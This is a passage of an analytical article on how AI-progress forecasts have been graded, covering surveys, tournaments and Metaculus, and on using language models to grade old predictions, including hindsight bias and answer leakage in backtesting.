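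This lopsidedness is typical of timing forecasts, and it can last for decades. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters also estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The probabilities here come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, and the AI experts' figures come from only five people.

| Date | Superforecasters: chance by then | AI experts: chance by then | Evidence for the superforecasters if it hasn't happened |
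|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 9% | 1.09 to 1 |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 1.9 to 1 |

If 2030 passes without an announcement, we'll have learned almost nothing about which group to trust. An announcement by then would favour the experts by 9 to 1.

Until the event happens, partial grades always favour whoever expected it latest. Someone who gave AGI no chance of arriving this century has had a perfect record every year so far, but would get the worst possible score if it did arrive. A sceptic's lead of 1.5 to 1 over a believer after several years without AGI is therefore only weak evidence that the sceptic's forecast was better.

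If a forecaster gave probabilities for several dates, the grader can treat each date as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the event had happened by then. Gneiting and Raftery describe a score for quantities, the *continuous ranked probability score*, that adds up the Brier scores at every possible threshold. For a date forecast, a grader can add up only the scores for dates that have already passed. The total is useful for comparing two forecasters, but the dates aren't separate pieces of evidence. A milestone that hasn't arrived by the end of 2025 hadn't arrived by the end of 2024 either, so multiplying the likelihood ratios for both years would count the same evidence twice. The grader should use only the ratio for the latest date.

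Many forecasters give only a median, and a median date that hasn't arrived is neither right nor wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2025 median for AGI was 2028, which is still ahead as of October 2026. We can't tell from that median how likely he thought AGI was to arrive before now. Two people with the same 2028 median could have put that probability at 5% and 35%. The fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet would favour the first forecast by 0.95/0.65, or about 1.5 to 1.

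A median forecast isn't proved wrong just because its date passes without AGI. A forecaster whose median is 2028 thinks there's a 50% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year. If it hasn't, the result favours someone who gave it a 10% chance of arriving by then over the forecaster who gave it 50%, but only by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1.

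## What graded AI forecasts have shown

It's too early to grade a forecast of AGI in 2028, but many forecasts about smaller matters can now be graded, such as those about benchmark scores, company revenues and wins at particular games. Researchers have graded several large sets of these forecasts, made between 2016 and 2026. The forecasters ranged from people who had published machine learning papers to readers of an AI newsletter.

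### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine learning researchers is best known for its forecast of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, but it also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing good Python code and creating a top-forty song. Respondents estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Each participant received a random selection of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), so the medians for different tasks come from different groups of people.

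The survey organisers hoped to eventually use the tasks to test the experts' forecasts. Their paper on the results, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), noted that respondents expected AI to reach many of the milestones within a decade, so the outcomes would provide evidence about how reliable individual experts were.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, graded the median forecasts six and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had publicly reached 10 of the 32 milestones. Because a task could be feasible up to a year before anyone did it, he compared that count with the probabilities the experts had given for five and a half years after the survey. Those probabilities implied about nine milestones, close to the total he counted.

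A total can be correct even when some of the individual forecasts are too high and others too low. Levermore scored the forecasts by rounding each probability down to the nearest one the experts had stated, and assigned 10% to the four most remote milestones.

| Probability after rounding | Milestones | Reached by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The four failures in the middle row were winning at *StarCraft*, winning at *Angry Birds*, winning Atari games after 20 minutes of training, and folding laundry as well as a person. The six successes in the top row included transcribing speech, writing Python and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concluded that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

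He gave the experts a Brier score of 0.19, but corrected it to 0.21 two days later after changing his mind about two milestones. Someone who gave every milestone the same 31% chance (10/32) would have scored 0.215. The experts' skill score relative to that constant forecast was about 0.12 before the correction and about 0.01 after.

The whole drop came from one of the two milestones Levermore reconsidered, which was whether a program could concisely explain how it plays a game. The experts had given that about 10%, so counting it as reached added (0.81 − 0.01)/32, or 0.025, to their average score. The other milestone, *StarCraft*, made no difference because they had given it 50%. If one debatable verdict out of 32 can remove nearly all of the experts' measured skill, we can't learn much from the data about how skilled they were.

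The constant forecast is also an unfair baseline, since it relies on the final count. The experts beat two baselines that were available at the time. Giving every milestone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, and predicting that AI would reach none of them would have scored 0.31. The experts clearly knew that AI would make substantial progress, and roughly how much, but they were much worse at predicting which milestones it would reach. Most of their success at telling likely milestones from unlikely ones came from one correct forecast, a 90% chance that AI would win the World Series of Poker.

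Levermore was more impressed, partly because the experts' forecasts scored better than altered versions of them. If the experts had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, their score would have worsened to about 0.27, and if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, to 0.29. (The post's first edition gave 0.26 and 0.27, but its summary and main text disagreed on which was which.) This supports the view that the experts' overall sense of pace was about right. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts randomly among the milestones and got 0.31, which he took as a sign that the experts knew which areas would move fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so his draw made the experts look better than they were.

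He worried that his rounding was unfair to the experts. If they gave a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted their forecast for five and a half years as 10%, when 14% would be closer. Drawing a straight line between the stated points instead gives a Brier score of about 0.22, so the rounding made almost no difference.

His verdicts on which milestones AI had reached matter more. He gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the true number. Readers commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* disputed his verdict that no program could yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. He had ChatGPT write about whaling and the industrial revolution, and a history teacher he knew gave the essay 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. He later said that GPT-4, released a few weeks after his cut-off date, probably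 met the test. Counting the essay milestone as reached would raise the experts' corrected score to about 0.24, slightly worse than a constant forecast.

The wording of the survey also affected the forecasts. Researchers asked how long it would be until AI had a 50% chance of producing a top-forty song gave a median of ten years. Others, asked for the chance of this happening within ten years, gave a median of 27.5%. Levermore graded only the first kind of answer. The problem persisted in the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2042, but the date for being able to automate every occupation was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

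Levermore expected to update his scoring after a year, but no newer version seems to have appeared. An update would be much more informative now, because the survey turned ten in mid-2026 and the experts had given 28 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years. It might also show some large misses. For example, the experts thought it would take 35 years for AI to have an even chance of winning the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. Nine years after the survey, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a different contest but not obviously an easier one for a machine.

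### Metaculus from 2018 to 2023

Metaculus has the longest series of graded AI forecasts. In its first AI tournament, from December 2018 to December 2019, users made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions that policy makers might care about. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that their average Brier score was 0.146 on the questions that had resolved by the end, and calls this notably better than an uninformed forecaster. A score of 0.146 beats the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. But if only 15% of the events happened, always saying 15% would have scored 0.128, so we can't tell how good 0.146 was without knowing the base rate.

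The most useful evidence comes from a later tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 and analysed in June 2023, when 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Overall, the crowd neither overestimated nor underestimated progress, but the results differed by subject.

| Subject | Error in the crowd's forecasts |
|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Too low |
| Computing power | Too high |
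| Number of papers in particular fields of AI | Too high |
| Economic measures, such as the value of technology companies | Slightly too high, but possibly by chance |

Open Philanthropy's analyst pointed out that some of the other measures had little to do with AI, which weakens the case that AI does surprisingly well on tidy tests while its effects on the world lag behind. One measure concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and some of which lack the graphics chips that AI training needs. Another, the number of papers posted within six months, may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field.

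When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often wrong by a wide margin. More than half of the true values that fell below the crowd's median also fell below its 10th percentile. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only a fifth would have. The biggest misses were also not close calls, such as a record broken just before a deadline.

Forecasts about two years ahead were no less accurate than those less than a year ahead, even though the more distant future should be harder to predict. The analysis may have had too few questions to detect a difference. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after them, so the results show how accurately the crowd forecast AI in the years before the boom.

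Earlier checks on Metaculus did not find that forecasters underestimated AI progress. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had tended to expect progress too soon. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts showed no lean in either direction on a separate series of questions from late 2019 and early 2020. If Metaculus forecasters did tend to underestimate AI progress, the tendency seems to have been limited to benchmarks, and perhaps to the early 2020s.

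### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and they were rewarded for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

Four of the resolved questions were about what AI systems could do. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability that each group had given to the actual outcome.

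| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school students | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

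Both groups underestimated progress on all four, but by different amounts. The benchmark figures are probably the chances they gave to a score at least that high. If so, the experts' 43.5% for QuALITY was barely an error, since results should land above a forecaster's median half the time. The Olympiad result, however, greatly surprised both groups.

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes probably had one main cause, which was that language models improved much faster than people expected. The evidence is therefore closer to a single result that favours the experts by about three to one than to four independent results, whose ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1.

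The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt found the same kind of error in a benchmark-forecasting experiment he ran between 2021 and 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and results on benchmarks such as MATH fell at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. This isn't fully independent confirmation either, because Steinhardt's forecasters and the tournament's both erred partly by underestimating the same improvement on the same benchmark.

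On the tournament's climate questions, forecasters expected too much progress, whereas on AI they had expected too little. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This may be because people who specialise in a technology are more optimistic about it.

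Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, which would put them around the 3rd percentile of the participants.

Even so, individual forecasters were no more accurate than forecasts that assumed either no change or a continuation of the recent trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat the trend forecast.

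This could easily mislead someone who cares only about AI. The simple rules did well partly because many of the other questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. For the MATH benchmark, "no change" would have been a very poor forecast.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whether accurate short-run forecasters held particular views on long-run dangers, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including several on AI's economic effects.

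### The survey for 2025

The largest recent set of graded AI forecasts comes from people much closer to the field. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI described the respondents as mostly junior. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. Most were AI Digest's followers on X or readers of its newsletter, so they were not typical of the public or of AI researchers.

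The respondents could also give ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and about a third of them did so.

| Benchmark | Best score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
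| Cybench: tasks from cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath: very difficult mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

A RE-Bench score of 1 matches a strong solution written by an engineer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the 0.61 shown for that benchmark. The second starting values for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath come from o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result upwards from 66.3% after first publishing its analysis, so the share of ranges in that row may refer to the older figure.

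These are good results for forecasts made a year ahead. On average, 81% of the benchmark ranges contained the answer, almost exactly the 80% that respondents claimed. Respondents to Carlini's questionnaire were severely overconfident, but they were different people, and most of their questions were about events further ahead. People careful enough to fill in an optional range may also be better calibrated than those who skip it.

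The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, partly by luck. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among respondents who answered before o3's announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. Combining the two groups happened to give 40%, close to the eventual result. If o3 had been announced a month later, the same people would have produced a much worse forecast.

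The same announcement may explain why respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the organisers' interim report (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), excluded o3's 71.7% because the model had made five attempts at each problem and kept the best. It listed 62% as the best single-attempt score in December 2024, so anyone who used 71.7% as a baseline started almost ten points too high. Epoch AI considered other explanations, such as companies working hard to improve on this particular benchmark, but still found the shortfall slightly puzzling.

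On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Judging by the reasons a few dozen people gave, some respondents didn't extend the existing trend because they thought the tasks looked hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, but the companies did publish them.

Some of the results in the table are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from a Gemini model that attempted only five of the seven tasks, and newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the graders used a somewhat different test from the one the forecasters had in mind.

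Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was no larger than chance would explain. The lack of a clear difference makes some sense, because people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how well those scores predict the ability to do a real job.

### Risk, revenue and public concern

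The forecasts for things other than benchmarks were worse. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerous its models were in four areas.

| Area | Median probability of a rise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously, from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
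| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The median forecasts on the three resolved questions have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. The score would have been 0.14 if the organisers had voided the question on weapons. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't be able to resolve that question, since OpenAI now tracked the danger differently. Epoch AI nevertheless resolved it as "yes" in its final table, partly because a later model seemed to meet the original definition. Many respondents had argued that models wouldn't devise truly new weapons, which seems to have been right, but they underestimated how much models could help people with only basic training.

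Respondents made their largest error on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Only 58% of respondents' 80% confidence ranges contained the result. The survey's outdated starting figure explains some of the error, but revenue still grew in a year to about 4.8 times the better starting estimate of $6.4 billion.

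The forecasters made the opposite error about public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%. The actual figure was 0.625%. Many probably chose a round number without much thought, but a few expected more than 5% because they thought job losses and safety worries would alarm the public.

### One forecaster's own grades

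Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the survey and then graded her own forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had submitted them on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. She found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3's sudden jump in performance made her assumptions outdated within days. She had also expected public concern to rise more than it did.

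Her revenue forecast was the worst of her answers. She predicted about $17 billion, and the result was about $30.5 billion. She later concluded that she must have multiplied the survey's outdated starting figure of about $4.5 billion by a growth rate. Applying the same rate to the more current figure of $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly half of her error.

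Cotra noticed that her mistakes contradicted the usual view that people underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful it will be. She felt that she had made the usual mistakes in earlier years, but couldn't be sure because she hadn't written those predictions down.

Other respondents whose views are well known also did well. According to the AI Futures Project, three of its people who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did better than most on Cybench and public concern, and worse on benchmarks where they had expected even faster progress. Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he was in charge of resolving the questions and choosing the scoring method, a precaution other forecasting contests could copy.

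### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, but its questions cover the period through the end of the year. Some of Cotra's own forecasts for 2026 can already be compared with what has happened.

Her median forecast for the three companies' combined annualised revenue in December 2026 was $110 billion, with an 80% chance that it would stay below $300 billion. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios put OpenAI near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources. If they're roughly right, two of the companies together have already passed her December median for all three, even though she had just graded her earlier forecasts as too low.

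Her benchmark forecast looks better. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, and she expected the top score to rise from 154 to 169. By September it stood at 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). She also expected METR's longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours, and noted that METR would need new tasks to measure this. METR warned in May that its existing tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so changes to the test could make this forecast hard to resolve.

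Cotra also listed five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would manage by the end of the year, and five that she was about 80% sure it would not. For example, she predicted that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for 20 guests, but not a wedding for 100. She expects to be right on about four of the five tasks in each list, so one miss per list would match her stated confidence. If she gets all ten right, some people will praise her foresight, but she will have been slightly underconfident.

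The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has produced very few results so far, but two early comparisons suggest that its members are too cautious. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, however, so a later and harder set could lower the official result.

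The panel's other early comparison concerned METR's 80% time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Within three weeks of the survey's opening, a system had passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two. The question hasn't resolved, but the record can't fall unless METR revises its method.

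### Who underestimated what

The common claim that everyone underestimates AI is true of only some graded forecasts. Forecasters underestimated progress on the tournament's four AI questions, in Steinhardt's experiment and on the Metaculus benchmark questions. But in the 2016 survey, experts got the number of milestones about right and were too optimistic about games and robots. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 and most of Cotra's benchmark forecasts were not too low either. Taylor graded a public prediction that an AI system would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%. The measurable parts of *AI 2027* also ran behind schedule in its first year.

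Some of this variation depends on who made the forecasts. The superforecasters in 2022 were skilled generalists, and many probably hadn't followed language models closely. The respondents in late 2024 followed AI closely enough to read a newsletter about it, and tended to expect enormous change within a few years. They were more accurate on benchmarks, but it isn't clear why. They may have known more, or learned from watching forecasters get the previous two years wrong. Or they may always expect fast progress and have happened to answer in a fast year. Separating these explanations would require asking both groups the same questions each year for several years.

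The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasts appear. People usually write forecasting questions about benchmarks that are new, difficult and starting to attract attention, rather than ones that AI has already mastered or that seem hopeless. Companies start trying to improve their scores on these benchmarks at the same time, so the questions may disproportionately cover the period when scores rise fastest. Forecasters who assume the average pace of AI progress would then underestimate progress on these benchmarks, even if they understood the field as a whole.

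Not all real-world effects lag behind benchmarks. In 2025, AI revenue grew far faster than even enthusiasts predicted, while public concern barely moved. In the early 2020s, growth in computing power and the number of AI papers fell short of forecasts. These quantities have different causes, so a forecaster's error on one is a poor guide to the likely error on another.

Above all, the gradings contain fewer independent results than they seem to. They include well over a hundred resolved questions, but many of the largest errors on benchmarks occurred because language models improved faster than people expected in the early 2020s. Counting each error as a separate failure would make forecasters look more consistently biased than they were. Raising every benchmark forecast in response to those errors would have improved the 2025 survey's medians for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened its median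 for SWE-bench Verified, which was already too high.

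## Grading old predictions with language models

Grading forecasts by hand is slow, so most graded collections contain only a few dozen. A language model can read thousands of old statements in an hour at little cost. But its training text includes years of writing about what happened next, so it has the same problem with hindsight as a human grader.

### A month of Hacker News

*Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) describes using a language model to grade old comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Karpathy had been reading threads from December 2015 and judging the comments in his head. He then pasted one thread into ChatGPT, which produced a more detailed analysis than his own, so he automated the process.

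1. A program downloaded the 30 articles on the site's front page for each of the 31 days of December 2015, with their comments.
2. It combined each article and its comments with the same instructions, which made 930 prompts.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking answered each prompt. The model could also browse the web, according to the project's front page, *HN Time Capsule*.
4. The program collected the letter grades that the model gave to individual commenters and averaged them for each user.

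The grading took about an hour and cost about $58, or six cents a thread.

Karpathy instructed the model to do six things in order: summarize the thread, describe what later happened to its subject, give awards for the "most prescient" and "most wrong" comments, point out anything else notable, grade individual commenters, and score how interesting the thread was in retrospect.

The *Hall of Fame* ranks 1,505 users, from an average of 3.83 (A-) down to 1.46 (D+). The last user received one D and three Fs, which would normally average 0.25, and a reader suspected a mistake. But Karpathy had used a method like the film site IMDb's, which moves averages based on few ratings towards the overall average. The published numbers fit a formula that gives each user three extra grades of about 3.07, roughly a B, so the last user's average becomes (1 + 3 × 3.07)/7 = 1.46.

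This adjustment is sensible, because without it someone with three lucky comments could easily come first. But it's quite weak, since the user in third place has only five grades and the next two have four each. Even the top user's 25 grades are less evidence than they seem, because nine of them mention the programming language Rust, and Rust's later success probably raised several of his grades at once.

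### What the grades measured

Some of the grades are for real forecasts, but many aren't.

| Comment in December 2015 | Grade | Was it a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5–10 years, JavaScript skills will no longer matter. | F | Yes, with a deadline |
| Version 2 of the language Go is two years away. | D | Yes, with a deadline |
| An account of how an American general changed his bombers' tactics in the Second World War | A | No, it was history |
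| A question about opportunities | C | No |
| A comment about the logistics of invitations | B- | No |
| An insult to jurors | F | No, it was an opinion |

The model labeled the question and the comment about invitations as containing no predictions, but still gave them different grades. Grading such comments affects the ranking. Four As give a user an average of 3.60 and 11th place. A C for one additional harmless question would have lowered that average to 3.40.

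Karpathy acknowledged the problem in the Hacker News discussion of the project, where several commenters looked up their own grades. One had received an A for saying that he hadn't seen a computer game corrupt its saved files. Another was surprised to be on the list because he thought he had deliberately avoided making predictions.

The instructions made this kind of error likely. Karpathy asked for a most prescient and a most wrong comment in every thread, even though some threads may have contained no predictions. He told the model to give a low interest score to threads with few predictions, but that score didn't affect the commenters' grades. A model that has to pick both comments in every thread will tend to read ordinary remarks as forecasts. For example, one commenter wrote that he would love to see Apple's Swift language on more platforms, and that it "could become a serious Javascript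 competitor". The model quoted the second part without the first and gave him a C-.

Another commenter got an F for doubting that ordinary blogs needed encrypted connections. He had added a note to the same comment thanking people for their replies and saying they had raised points he hadn't considered. Changing his mind within the discussion should have counted in his favour.

### Hindsight in the instructions

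Karpathy told the model to use "our benefit of hindsight" and asked for a single grade, which didn't separate whether a prediction came true from whether it had been reasonable. His instructions also had the model summarize how things turned out before it interpreted the comments. A language model's earlier output influences what it writes next, so the summary could affect how it interpreted a vague comment.

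He also didn't ask for a probability, a rating of how difficult the prediction was at the time, or a comparison with a simple rule. Two comments on AI show why these omissions matter. One commenter dismissed the December 2015 announcement of OpenAI as a publicity stunt. The model gave this a D because OpenAI's technical impact had been enormous. But most new research laboratories don't change the world, and a commenter who doubted all of them would usually be right. Another got a D partly for calling AI a "glorified calculator" that had nothing to do with intelligence. This is mainly a claim about what intelligence is, and some people still hold it despite what AI systems have done since.

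A successful prediction can also look harder than it was. The model praised a commenter for expecting the virtual-reality company Oculus to do better in the long run than the smartwatch maker Pebble. Pebble shut down about a year later, so the commenter was right. But Facebook had already bought Oculus for about $2 billion in 2014, so this was a fairly safe prediction.

One user thought he owed his high rank mostly to predicting that little would change, for example that visual programming languages would not catch on. Other readers objected that anyone can predict that the sun will rise tomorrow. One suggested weighting each prediction by how unlikely it had seemed at the time.

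The model sometimes allowed for what people knew in 2015. It gave a B- to someone whose worry about interference had turned out to be exaggerated, because raising it "was reasonable given the information at the time". But Karpathy hadn't asked for this, so a commenter with a reasonable worry would get a lower grade if the model didn't make that allowance.

The model also recognised many usernames, and Karpathy thought this had slightly biased its grades. Hiding the names might not be enough, since a model may be able to identify well-known writers by their style. The examples in the instructions also paired usernames with invented grades, including an F for "fsflover", and one reader worried that this might lead the model to mark down supporters of free software.

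### What the method does well

The project avoids several errors common in human grading. Karpathy chose the threads by a fixed rule (every front-page article in one month), so the collection includes comments that nobody remembered. Each grade links to the original comment, which is how readers found the mistakes. The model also had no 2015 predictions of its own to misremember or defend, unlike Ray Kurzweil, who graded his own predictions.

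The model may still have learned hindsight bias from other people. Much of what people have written about deep learning since 2015 explains why it succeeded, and far less explains why it might have failed. A model trained on this text could easily rate the outcome as more predictable than it was. Karpathy spent a few hours browsing the results but didn't report comparing a random sample of grades with human ones, so we don't know whether the bad grades readers found were typical.

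One team has been trying to use models for more careful grading by automating parts of the method that the consultancy Arb used on science-fiction writers, which rates predictions for both correctness and difficulty. The team described its early results as promising and asked readers of an online forum what would make them trust the grades. One reader wanted the team to choose forecasters more or less at random, including people who weren't famous for their predictions, and said he wouldn't cite a hand-picked comparison to a policymaker. Another wanted to look up the exact wording of every prediction, or at least of a large random sample. The team planned to publish a ranking of many thinkers as well as reports on individuals, and agreed that the ranking needed a broad selection.

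In 2026, The Economist used AI to check the predictions in its leaders, the unsigned editorials that give the magazine's opinion. One leader warned in 1999 that the price of oil could fall to dangerously low levels, but the price roughly doubled by the end of that year. A model can't recover a probability that the writer never gave. A magazine that grades itself also has a stake in the result, which can affect the grades even if a model assigns them, because its staff choose the instructions and decide what counts as a prediction.

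The start-up Preseen is trying to score news pundits' track records to decide which of them its forecasting system should draw on, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. If pundits get high scores for describing the present well, as happened with some of the Hacker News grades, the scores won't help much with forecasting.

### Can a model ignore what it knows?

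*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test of hindsight bias in language models, similar to the experiments on people. The test compares a model's answers under two conditions to check for a shift towards the true value. It works best with facts the model hasn't learned, because otherwise both answers may reflect the true value.

Researchers have begun to study related problems. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines whether luck in past outcomes affects the next decision of a model that writes itself lessons from experience. This is close to outcome bias, since the model could learn the wrong lesson from a good decision that ended badly. *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (2026), which that paper cites, studies how seeing later data affects models' medical judgments. Grading a comment about technology is a different task, so any bias there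 would need to be measured separately.

More evidence comes from tests of models as forecasters. To measure how well a model forecasts without waiting months for the answers, researchers often ask it about events that have already happened, a method called *backtesting*. Rating the difficulty of an old prediction is nearly the same task, because the model has to estimate how likely something looked before it happened.

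*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date fails because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge comes from after that date. Another paper, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the answers. Baruch Fischhoff's students also struggled when he asked them to ignore an outcome.

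### How answers leak into tests

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of questions can give away the answers even if they aren't in a model's training data. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects questions from 2020 about whether things will happen by 2040, and keeps only the ones that already have an answer. Every answer will be "yes", because nobody can be sure of a "no" until 2040. A forecaster who notices this can get a perfect score without knowing anything about the subjects.

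Writing questions from later news creates a subtler problem, because events affect which questions get written. If a company closes in 2024, journalists will write less about it in 2025, so a program that turns 2025 articles into questions will produce fewer about that company. Someone writing questions before the closure might have asked several about the company's performance in 2025. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the researcher could already have confirmed any possible answer.

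Search engines leak answers too, even when they return only old pages. In one example, a search limited to earlier dates returned an article about how the Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A model could reasonably infer from such a result that something unusual had happened.

Small leaks matter when forecasters' scores are close. On one set of past questions, the AIA Forecaster system had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. If leaks affected the same share of questions and reduced the error on each from 0.11 to zero, they would improve the average score by about 0.0018, more than half of the system's lead. Each question can involve several searches, so the share of affected questions could be higher.

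*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* tries to find leaks by splitting a model's explanation into separate claims, checking when each piece of information became available and estimating how much each leaked claim influenced the forecast. It also describes a system that allows only claims with verified dates into the final answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead measures the leakage and adjusts the scores. The safest test is still to ask about events that haven't happened yet. AI systems have done well on these too, with one winning the Metaculus Cup, a live forecasting tournament, in September 2026 and others coming second and fifth, as Hindustan Times reported.

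### Separating the steps

Several problems with the Hacker News grades come from asking one model to do everything at once. A fairer procedure would divide the work.

1. **Extract the predictions.** One model reads the old discussion without usernames and restates each prediction with its deadline, its probability if there is one, and a test. It can return an empty list. Restating the predictions also removes most clues to who wrote them.
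2. **Rate the difficulty.** A second model estimates how likely each event looked, using only documents from before the prediction. Ideally its training data also ends before that date. Researchers have trained models on text divided by date, though a model limited to older text has less to learn from and may be weaker.
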